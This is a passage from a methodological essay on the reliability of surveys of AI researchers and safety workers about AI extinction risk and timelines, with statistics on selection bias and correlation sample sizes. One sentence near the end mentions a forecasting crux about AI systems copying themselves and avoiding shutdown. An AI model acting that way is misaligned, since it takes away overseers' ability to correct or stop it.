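AI Impacts also rules out a large effect from people quitting when they saw questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, which AI Impacts takes to mean that they saw the last question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% quit before the end and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a probability of 5%.

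This covers only people who answered at least one question. Another 492 opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see no more than three pages, and only the third mentions extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. But if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, adding them would lower the share of people giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall slightly below 5%. That scenario is very unlikely, but the group is large enough that AI Impacts can't rule out an effect on the median based on size alone.

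### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of the survey team said they had no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Another commenter suggested looking up the demographics of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023, using public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

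| Group | How common among respondents | What the group's answers were like |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same 5% median extinction risk as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| People with 1,000+ citations | 69% of the base rate | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% overall |
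| People in Asia | 84% of the base rate | Earlier HLMI and higher extinction risk |

Mitchell was right that senior people respond less, but their absence doesn't seem to have raised the risk estimates. Respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their current field were somewhat less worried, though 48% of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Women make up only about a tenth of the population, so their absence can't matter much. Including more people from Asia would make the overall forecast earlier and more pessimistic, which is the opposite of what critics suspect.

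These groups can't have affected the correlation between timelines and risk much either. Differences between Asian and other respondents contribute about -0.03 to it, and raising the Asian share of respondents to its level in the population would change that contribution by far less than 0.01.

However, two people with the same job, gender, region and citation count can have opposite opinions about AI, and one may answer while the other doesn't. All the response patterns in the earlier table could occur within every demographic group, and a comparison of demographics would miss them. To find out what non-respondents believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three did, and the researchers found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But three people are too few to rule out much, and they had also chosen to answer.

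### People who had barely thought about AI risk

AI Impacts' most direct evidence about motivation is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. These people had at most discussed it a few times, so they probably didn't take a 15-minute survey out of concern about it. AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people aren't responsible for the median.

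That is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey, but it does little to address well-informed skeptics who refused. Someone like Dietterich has thought about these questions a great deal, so dropping the respondents who have also done so can't reveal that he is missing.

Grace and colleagues also published a table that shouldn't be used in this argument. It shows that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The next table puts the same group's median at 5%. The two figures can't both be right, because if 71% answered above 10%, the median must be above 10% too.

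AI safety enthusiasts are also too few to have affected the correlation much. Suppose the roughly 10% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject all had short timelines and high risk estimates, while everyone else was evenly divided on both questions, with no correlation between their two answers. The correlation in the whole sample would be 0.09, so a much stronger one would need another explanation.

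### How much selection would it take?

In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one of lilly's critics estimated how large the response bias would have to be to change the result substantially. The survey reported that 40% of researchers give disaster at least a 10% chance. If the true share were 20%, concerned people would have to be about three times as likely to respond as others. The commenter thought this implausible for a survey about "progress in AI", since response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5 to 1. A difference of that size would mean the true share was 30% if concerned people were more likely to respond, or 50% if they were less likely.

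Selective response could more easily shift the median of 5%. In the sample, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be only half, and any stronger selection would put the true median below 5%. There is slight evidence that this might have happened. In 2019, a different team surveyed authors from two of the same conferences, using the same five outcomes. The response rate was slightly higher, but the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so a trend in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Differences in who answered or in the rest of the questionnaire could explain it.

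ESPAI's checks therefore make it hard to believe that only a small fringe of researchers takes catastrophic risk seriously, but they are weaker evidence on whether the typical researcher would put that risk at 5% or 2%.

They provide even less reassurance about correlations, because the most misleading pattern leaves no trace in the averages. If people with matching pairs of beliefs are *k* times as likely to respond as people with mixed views, and each belief is held by half the population, two unrelated beliefs will have a correlation of

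r = (k − 1) / (k + 1)

If the ratio were 1.5, which the commenter found plausible, response rates would be 18% and 12%, and the correlation would be 0.20. The share with short timelines and the share with high risk estimates would both be exactly right, so checking either answer alone could not reveal the problem. Nobody has measured whether people with mixed views are in fact less likely to respond.

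### Checking the correlation itself

A researcher could use ESPAI's data to calculate the correlation between timelines and risk among people who had thought little about the subject. If it is as strong among them as in the rest of the sample, people with a side to defend probably didn't create it. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because people who have thought little about AI risk may not have connected it with their timelines.

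Another option is to compare people who answered immediately with those who needed several reminders. In 2022, reminders raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. With a similar split in 2023, a researcher could again detect a difference of about 0.10 between the two groups' correlations. A much weaker correlation among late respondents would suggest that it is weaker still among those who never answered, although people who answer after four reminders may not resemble people who ignore them all.

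The best evidence would come from a higher response rate in a random sample. lilly proposed inviting only 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. Even if 30% responded, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 needed to pay each of ESPAI's respondents $50. Grace replied that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. AI Impacts has since said it could pay some people much more than $50 to estimate the bias.

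A follow-up survey to check the correlation could be much shorter than ESPAI. It would need to ask every respondent only two questions, one about timelines and one about conditional risk. With 1,200 responses, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.06, so the survey could detect the correlation of 0.20 that a modest reluctance to respond among people with mixed views could produce.

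## What can surveys of the AI safety community show?

Researchers can use conference records to see who publishes on AI, but nobody has a list of the people who work on AI safety. In 2025, an organization-by-organization count came to about 1,100 full-time workers, up from roughly 400 in 2022. Readers disputed it. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put the center's technical safety staff at about 18, while the count had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics. The count also left out many Chinese groups and university researchers who do safety work but don't call it that.

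Even with a complete list of people in the field, researchers would still have to decide whom to survey. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* presents interviews with 17 people, none of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which many of the interviewees criticized. One commenter doubted that a "representative sample" of the field has a definite meaning. It could mean a random draw from everyone who has ever done safety work, or a sample that gives influential people more weight, and the two samples would probably have different average views.

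The beliefs a survey tries to measure also affect who joins the field. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, or who doesn't expect advanced AI until 2150, has little reason to start a career in reducing that risk now. People who worry mainly about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a meeting about existential risk. Even a 100% response rate wouldn't remove this selection, because it happens before the survey begins.

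### How people came to take part

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers to take a survey in August 2020, and 75 responded (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people, including MIRI researchers and people working on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Forty-four replied, and none of them named DeepMind as their employer.

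Later surveys relied more on open invitations. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) recruited about 125 researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, almost entirely through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people for a survey about AI progress in 2025, mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the answers, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Neither survey has a meaningful response rate, since nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

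The most senior sample comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Its organizers polled attendees that February and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. One critic said the guest list favored one school of thought that makes up perhaps 30% of views on the subject. An organizer replied that this was fair for an event focused on existential risk.

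*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a self-selected audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and the paper matched the before and after answers of 89 of them.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
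| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, because humanity did too little technical safety research | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | The same, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | 421 | "Extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, if HLMI exists | Above 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
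| Harvard, before the talk | 89 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| Harvard, after the talk | 89 | The same | 60–80% |

### Seven medians that don't form a series

The increase down the last column does not by itself show that alarm has risen steeply since 2020. The first two surveys were only nine months apart and went to several of the same organizations, yet their medians differ by a factor of two or three. Clarke and colleagues included catastrophes from war and deliberate misuse, while Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that fail to do what people want. The broader definition should have produced the higher median, but it produced the lower one.

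Differences in who answered could explain part of the gap. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Clarke and colleagues' survey. The MIRI group's median on the second question was 70%. But the median is still 26% if we leave out MIRI and everyone who didn't name an employer, so MIRI can't account for most of the gap. The answer format may matter more. Bensinger left a blank for the number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

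The phrase "drastically less" may also have raised the answers, since a person could give a probability of 30% without expecting anyone to die. Bensinger would count a loss of 10% of humanity's long-term potential as drastic, while other readers took the phrase to mean losing most of it. One respondent couldn't tell whether it covered a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still.

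Answers can also be hard to compare because people treat disempowerment differently. One Summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 people did not count disempowerment as "doom". The Summit question also did not mention AI, and one attendee said that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

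People answering the Harvard question were asked to assume that companies would face little outside interference, so someone who expects strict regulation could give a high answer and still think disaster unlikely. They also chose from seven ranges instead of entering their own number. The median is usually reported as rising from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of two neighboring ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%.

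Some surveys don't ask how likely a disaster is. The main questions from Clarke and colleagues asked people to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and say which of five scenarios was responsible, so the answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, polled 111 national security professionals in 2026, 93% of whom had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The main risk figure in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* is that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One person's threshold might be 1% and another's 30%, so the 61% can't be converted into a risk estimate.

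Published lists of famous people's estimates mix definitions too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven estimates, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or disempowerment. If people on such a list define the word differently, any correlation between their estimates and their timelines will partly reflect how their definitions vary with their timelines.

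### A correlation among people who are already worried

The Summit's organizers reported a correlation of -0.25 between attendees' predicted dates for AGI and their risk estimates, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates.

Two of the usual artefacts can't easily explain this correlation. Attendees gave their timelines as years and their risks as percentages, so a habit of writing high percentages wouldn't link the two. The risk question had a deadline of 2100, but everyone's date for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, at least 55 years earlier. Chance is harder to rule out, because with 59 people, two unrelated beliefs would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in eighteen.

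If the link between timelines and risk is real, it could be much stronger among AI researchers in general, because people selected for their concern differ less in how much risk they see. Suppose the correlation among all AI researchers were -0.50 and the safety community were simply the tenth who see the most risk. By the range restriction formula, the correlation within the community would be only about -0.23. The Summit result is consistent with this, but it would be equally consistent with timelines and risk being unrelated among other researchers and something about life in the community linking them.

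The second possibility is worth taking seriously. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes the safety community as an echo chamber where a high P(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. If short timelines signal the same thing, people who care more about belonging will overstate their P(doom) and understate their timelines. Some people feel pressure in the other direction. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to claims that they expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%.

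Extending the Summit's trend to everyone else would also be a mistake. Half of the attendees expected AGI between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The correlation then implies that estimated risk falls by roughly 1.5 points for each year later that someone expects AGI. If that trend stayed linear, the estimate would reach zero for someone who expects AGI in the late 2050s. Risk can't fall below zero, so the relationship must flatten somewhere, but a sample with no dates after 2045 can't show where.

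Selection seems to have hidden a different link at Harvard, between knowing about AI risk and worrying about it. Field's least informed experts were also the least concerned, and *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports a similar link among AI researchers. In the Harvard audience, familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with risk estimates before the talk, and newcomers were already about as worried as people who had read a great deal. We would expect this if people who know little about AI risk and don't worry about it rarely attend talks on it.

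An hour later, a correlation had appeared between familiarity and estimated risk. The rank correlation was -0.25, opposite in direction to Field's. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. A researcher who had polled this audience only on the way out would have concluded that people who know less about AI risk fear it more.

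### Adding a worried sample to a general one

The AI Digest survey is the easiest of these to compare with ESPAI because it used the same definition of HLMI and also asked how likely HLMI is to lead to "extremely bad" outcomes.

Half of AI Digest's forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Among the 875 people in ESPAI's 2023 round who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, about 15% named 2030 or earlier. About 40% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if the two beliefs were unrelated within each sample, pooling the 421 forecasters with the 875 researchers would produce a correlation of about 0.12 between expecting HLMI by 2030 and seeing a high risk. A correlation that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it would reflect only the difference between AI Digest's readers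 and conference authors.

A smaller sample distorts the correlation less. Adding the Summit's 59 attendees to the same researchers would produce a correlation of only a few hundredths. A sample can also be mislabeled. According to AI Impacts, the XPT's organizers invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, although he wasn't one.

### Sceptics who won't give a number

No survey of comparable size has targeted people who think the risk is negligible. Many of them would also refuse to answer the central question. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has declined to give an exact probability, saying only that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. The figure of "under 0.01%" listed beside his name is someone else's attempt to put a number on a view like that.

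The essay from AI as Normal Technology makes the fullest case for distrusting the numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but there is no record of events similar to extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it. A forecaster's track record can't make up for this. In the essay's example, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who habitually overstates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record.

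The essay argues against basing policy on the estimates but explicitly accepts forecasting as academic research. Beliefs can be correlated without being accurate. But if people are making up their numbers on the spot, as the essay suggests, random error in their answers will weaken any real correlation.

If sceptics don't answer a survey, the measured correlation between timelines and risk estimates could shift either way, depending on when the sceptics expect advanced AI. Suppose 80 people answer. Their dates for HLMI average 25 years away with a standard deviation of 15 years, their risk estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the two are unrelated. Another 20 people, who all think the risk is practically zero, refuse to answer.

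| When the 20 missing sceptics expect HLMI | Correlation among the 80 | Correlation among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In 60 years | 0 | -0.29 |
| In 25 years | 0 | 0 |
| In 10 years | 0 | +0.17 |

In the first row, the survey fails to detect a real package of beliefs because the people whose answers would reveal it stayed out of the sample. In the last row, the sample lacks people who expect powerful AI soon and aren't afraid of it. If they had been included, earlier expected dates would have gone with lower estimates of risk.

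We don't know which row is closest to the truth, and sceptics' timelines can be as hard to determine as their risk estimates. The essay cites a forecast from the site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. It agrees only because the Metaculus question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which the essay considers nearly irrelevant to policy. Counting that agreement as a short timeline would put the essay in the last row, while a question about machines replacing every worker might well put it in the first.

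Some sceptics do give numbers when a researcher insists. When asked for his probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, the philosopher David Thorstad answered 0.00002%. That is far below the Summit's 25%, but it wouldn't have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of superforecasters in the XPT. A survey could include more people like LeCun by offering "less than 1 in 10,000" as an answer. Respondents wouldn't have to invent a precise figure, and researchers could still use the answer in a rank correlation.

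### What the group can tell us about itself

The best reason to survey safety workers is that they have spent the most time on the question. Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. A survey of the public would get very few answers under that rule. Even so, the respondents disagreed with each other and were unsure of their own estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For each of the five scenarios, at least one person put the probability that it would be responsible for a catastrophe at 70% or more, while most people gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less.

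Surveys of the AI safety community can still show how beliefs differ within it, even if the same patterns don't hold elsewhere. At the Summit, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward spending less. This split matters whatever other AI researchers think, because the attendees help decide where money and researchers go. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI before 2030 also predicted higher AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025 than people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that this link wasn't guaranteed, because some people expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that it brings HLMI much closer. The two groups' benchmark forecasts turned out about equally accurate.

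When asked whether people who found one scenario likely also favored others, Clarke reported only weak correlations. But respondents were dividing a fixed total, the probability of a single catastrophe, among five scenarios and an "other" category. As with ESPAI's five outcomes, the fixed total alone would make the correlations negative, averaging -0.20 here if all six answers varied equally. The weak correlations are therefore no evidence against a general sense of doom, which would show up in people's overall risk estimates and not in how they divide that risk among scenarios.

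These surveys can also correct community members' beliefs about one another. Before his survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10% chance of a drastically worse future because of unsolved technical problems. On his closest question, 11 of 19 did. In 2024, most of the researchers who answered Berg and colleagues did not expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did. A forum post may have drawn people with unusually long timelines, in which case their guess about everyone else could have been right. Otherwise, people inside the field had assumed that its most alarmed members were typical, and an outsider who judged the community by its publications could easily do the same.

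## How many people does a trustworthy correlation need?

The Summit's correlation of -0.25 came from 59 people. If the organizers had asked the same questions of a different 59 people from the same community, they would have got a somewhat different number. A sample that gives a usable average can still be far too small to measure a correlation, and several of the best-known studies of AI risk have fewer than 100 people in each group.

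### The margin of error on a correlation

A correlation can't go above 1. If the true value is 0.80, a sample can overshoot it by at most 0.20 but can undershoot it by much more, so a simple "plus or minus" around the observed value is misleading. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale so that samples scatter about equally in both directions:

z = artanh r = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z, which is the typical distance between a sample's value and the true one, depends only on the number of people:

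standard error = 1 / √(n − 3)

The ends of a 95% confidence interval are the values 1.96 standard errors below and above z, converted back into correlations. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 surveys.

Suppose 22 people's answers have a correlation of 0.40. Then z is 0.424 and its standard error is 1/√19 = 0.229, so the interval for z runs from -0.026 to 0.873, which converts to correlations from -0.03 to 0.70. The answers are compatible with both no link and a very strong one. A correlation of 0.25 among 111 people, the size of Field's survey, has an interval from 0.07 to 0.42. A link probably exists, but it could be negligible or substantial. For the Summit, the interval runs from -0.48 to 0.01.

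| People | Interval if the observed correlation is 0.20 | Interval if it is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | -0.24 to 0.57 | -0.03 to 0.70 |
| 88 | -0.01 to 0.39 | 0.21 to 0.56 |
| 264 | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| 1,714 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.36 to 0.44 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. But the interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled, so a larger sample doesn't correct errors caused by how the questions were asked. For example, mixing ESPAI's two timing formats could create a correlation of 0.15 between two unrelated dates. With 1,700 people, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.20, which excludes the true correlation of zero.

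Small samples also exaggerate the correlations that researchers notice. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the true correlation is 0.20, every result that passes this test will be more than twice the true size.

The problem gets worse when a survey covers many beliefs. Field's nine statements make 36 pairs, and so do the nine questions on Heninger's list. If none of the beliefs were related, we would still expect about two of the 36 correlations to have intervals that exclude zero. To keep the chance of any false positive at about 5%, a researcher with 111 respondents would need to ignore correlations below 0.30, rather than below the 0.19 cutoff for a single pair.

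### When does a correlation settle down?

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, asked how many people a study needs before adding more barely changes the correlation. In one of their data sets, the correlation between two personality scales was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. It didn't stay within 0.10 of its final value until 161 people had taken part.

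To find out how typical this was, they simulated populations with known correlations and drew 100,000 samples from each. They recalculated the correlation after adding each person, from the 20th to the 1,000th, and recorded the sample size at which it came within about 0.10 of the true value and stayed there.

| True correlation | People needed for 80% of samples to settle | People needed for 95% |
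|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 252 | 470 |
| 0.20 | 238 | 446 |
| 0.40 | 181 | 342 |
| 0.70 | 65 | 129 |

Schönbrodt and Perugini concluded that a typical study should have close to 250 people and that few have a good reason to use fewer than 150. Schönbrodt, under the username nicebread, later corrected a mistake in their code in *corEvol*. A misplaced parenthesis had switched off the Fisher transformation, so the program measured the 0.10 margin in ordinary correlation units. With the transformation on, the answer is about 260 people whatever the true correlation. The difference hardly matters for weak correlations, and they came to prefer the ordinary units anyway.

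The figure of 250 is stricter than most surveys need, because it requires the correlation to stay close to its true value as more people join. A survey with a fixed sample size only needs its final estimate to be close. If the true correlation is 0.20, the standard error formula implies that about 150 people give an 80% chance of an estimate within 0.10 of it, and about 355 give a 95% chance.

Correcting a correlation for random error in the answers raises the number of people needed. Kretzschmar and Gignac (2019), in *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?*, found that corrected correlations need close to 490 people in typical research. The correction enlarges the sampling error along with the correlation. If both questions have a reliability of 0.7, the margin of error grows by a factor of 1.4, and offsetting this takes twice as many people.

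Correlations involving timeline answers may require even more people. Schönbrodt and Perugini found that moderately skewed data made little difference, but they didn't test anything as extreme as ESPAI's largest dates. Using ranks mostly solves this, and the interval for a rank correlation of 0.40 is only about 4% wider than for an ordinary correlation of the same size.

### The XPT's four small groups

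The XPT is well known for its participants' disagreement about AI, but only 29 of them were AI experts. Grace and colleagues quote the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 with 95% intervals.

| Group | People | Median | Interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 29 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | about 30 | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
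| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer draws thousands of new panels from the original answers, allowing repeats, and records the median of each. They show how much the median might change with different participants. Readers have mistaken them for a measure of how unsure each forecaster was.

The AI experts' median could plausibly be anywhere in a twentyfold range, so there is no good evidence that they are more worried than the nuclear and biological specialists. They seem more worried than the superforecasters. The two groups' intervals overlap slightly, but a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale puts the true ratio of their medians between about 1.3 and 50, with 8 as the best estimate.

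Correlations within these groups are even harder to estimate precisely. If timelines and risk were unrelated, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to 0.37 in either direction among the 29 AI experts, and up to 0.51 among the 15 general experts. Pooling everyone would reduce the margin to about 0.15, but the groups hold very different views, and those differences could themselves create a correlation.

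Critics have also objected to who the experts were. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI risk a top priority, so their overrepresentation could raise the experts' median. It could also affect correlations. Suppose meetup attendees expect AI sooner and see more risk than other participants, by one standard deviation in each case, and the beliefs are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between the two beliefs would then be 0.20 among the experts and 0.08 among the superforecasters.

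The objection has limits. Much of the research on existential risk happens in or near the movement, so a panel without its members would leave out many of the people who know the subject best. The experts' other answers also don't seem to repeat the movement's views. The domain experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. One reader had expected the movement's members to lower that estimate, because they usually consider nuclear war much less likely than AI to cause extinction.

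Dropout may have changed the panel too. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments about extinction. This is a guess, since nobody gave the participants a personality test. One participant who finished gave more ordinary reasons for staying, including the prize money and having promised to take part.

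### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

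| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The two groups agreed that it would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

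Whether timelines and risk go together among these 22 people depends on the milestone. The group medians suggest almost no link for powerful AI, but they are 405 years apart for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world. That second milestone is nearly a risk question itself. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity by 2100 must also expect it to be in control by then, so part of the link would follow from the definitions.

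Any correlation across the two camps would also overstate the correlation in the general population, because the institute left out people whose risk estimates fell between the camps. Suppose the correlation between some belief and estimated risk is 0.20 in a whole population, and a researcher recruits only from the tenth who see the most risk and the tenth who see the least. By the range formula, the correlation in the sample would be about 0.35. With 22 people, its 95% confidence interval would still run from -0.08 to 0.67.

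Recruiting the camps from different communities can also create a correlation that exists within neither camp. The institute noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Suppose superforecasters are more conscientious than AI safety experts by one within-camp standard deviation, and the camps' risk estimates differ by four. Even if conscientiousness is unrelated to risk estimates inside each camp, the correlation across all 22 people will be -0.40. It would look as if conscientious people worry less about AI, but the correlation would only reflect that one camp came mostly from forecasting tournaments.

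With only 11 people in each camp, a study can detect a correlation within one camp only if it is stronger than about 0.60. Subtracting each camp's average from its members' scores and pooling all 22 people lowers the threshold to 0.43, but most correlations in this field are likely to be weaker than that.

None of this counts against the project's purpose, which was to find out why the groups disagreed. Its best candidate for a question that would settle the disagreement by 2030 was whether evaluators would find AI systems capable of copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. That finding does not depend on how common either group's view is among experts.

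### Following the same people

LEAP comes closer to the sample size a correlation needs. It started in 2025 with 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute sought out prominent experts instead of drawing names at random. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work for one of five leading AI companies. The public group is mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

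Even here, the subgroups are small. The institute compared the four kinds of expert with each other on many questions and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. But a comparison between 76 computer scientists and 68 economists will often miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so the results rule out a large gap between the professions but not a modest one.

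About two-thirds of the original panel of roughly 400, or 264 experts and superforecasters, answered both the first wave and the one in April and May 2026. Some of the others may have missed only one of the two waves rather than dropped out, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives no dropout rate in its report on the 2026 wave. If people who expected little from AI lost interest and left, the remaining panel would have a narrower range of views, which would weaken correlations.

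The same people answer every wave, so a researcher can pair a timeline from one month with a risk estimate from another. This removes most of the effect of asking the two questions together. With 264 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be 0.12.

Repeating questions makes an even better test possible. Suppose someone habitually writes high percentages, which adds the same amount *h* to every answer. The change in their answer between two waves is

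(new belief + h) − (old belief + h) = new belief − old belief

Comparing changes in each person's answers removes the effect of a constant answering habit and of anything else that stays the same, such as a gloomy temperament or membership of a movement. If the people who moved their timelines earlier also raised their risk estimates, the link can't come from those sources. It could still come from news that affected both answers, although that would be a real change in what people believe.

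The drawback is that most people don't change their minds much in nine months. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-point scale, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down. When real changes are small, random error makes up more of the difference between two answers. If a question has a reliability of 0.8 and the answers in the two waves have a correlation of 0.7, the reliability of the change is

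(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33

If this held for both timelines and risk, a true correlation of 0.40 between the changes would appear as 0.13. A panel of 264 people would detect a correlation that weak only about 58% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, would take about 440 people.

LEAP has not yet collected the answers this test requires. The 2026 wave was the first to repeat a question from the original wave, but that question was about AI's overall impact, not timelines or risk. The institute would have to ask about both timelines and risk in one wave and again in a later one, preferably after a year or more, when more people will have changed their minds.

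### How 2,778 respondents become 20

ESPAI looks large enough for any correlation. But AI Impacts gave most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, so far fewer people answered any particular pair. Because it made these assignments independently, we can estimate the overlap by multiplying. In 2023, 774 of the 2,778 respondents gave usable answers about FAOL and 655 estimated the risk of extinction within 100 years:

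774 × 655 / 2,778 = 182

About 91 of them would have received each timing format. The next table applies the same calculation to other pairs of questions, including the one on takeoff, which 282 people answered. The margins apply to correlations near zero.

| Pair of questions | Expected overlap | Margin of error | Overlap in each timing format | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI date, and how good or bad HLMI would be | 1,668 | 0.05 | 834 | 0.07 |
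| HLMI date, and extinction at any time | 815 | 0.07 | 408 | 0.10 |
| HLMI date, and extinction within 100 years | 404 | 0.10 | 202 | 0.14 |
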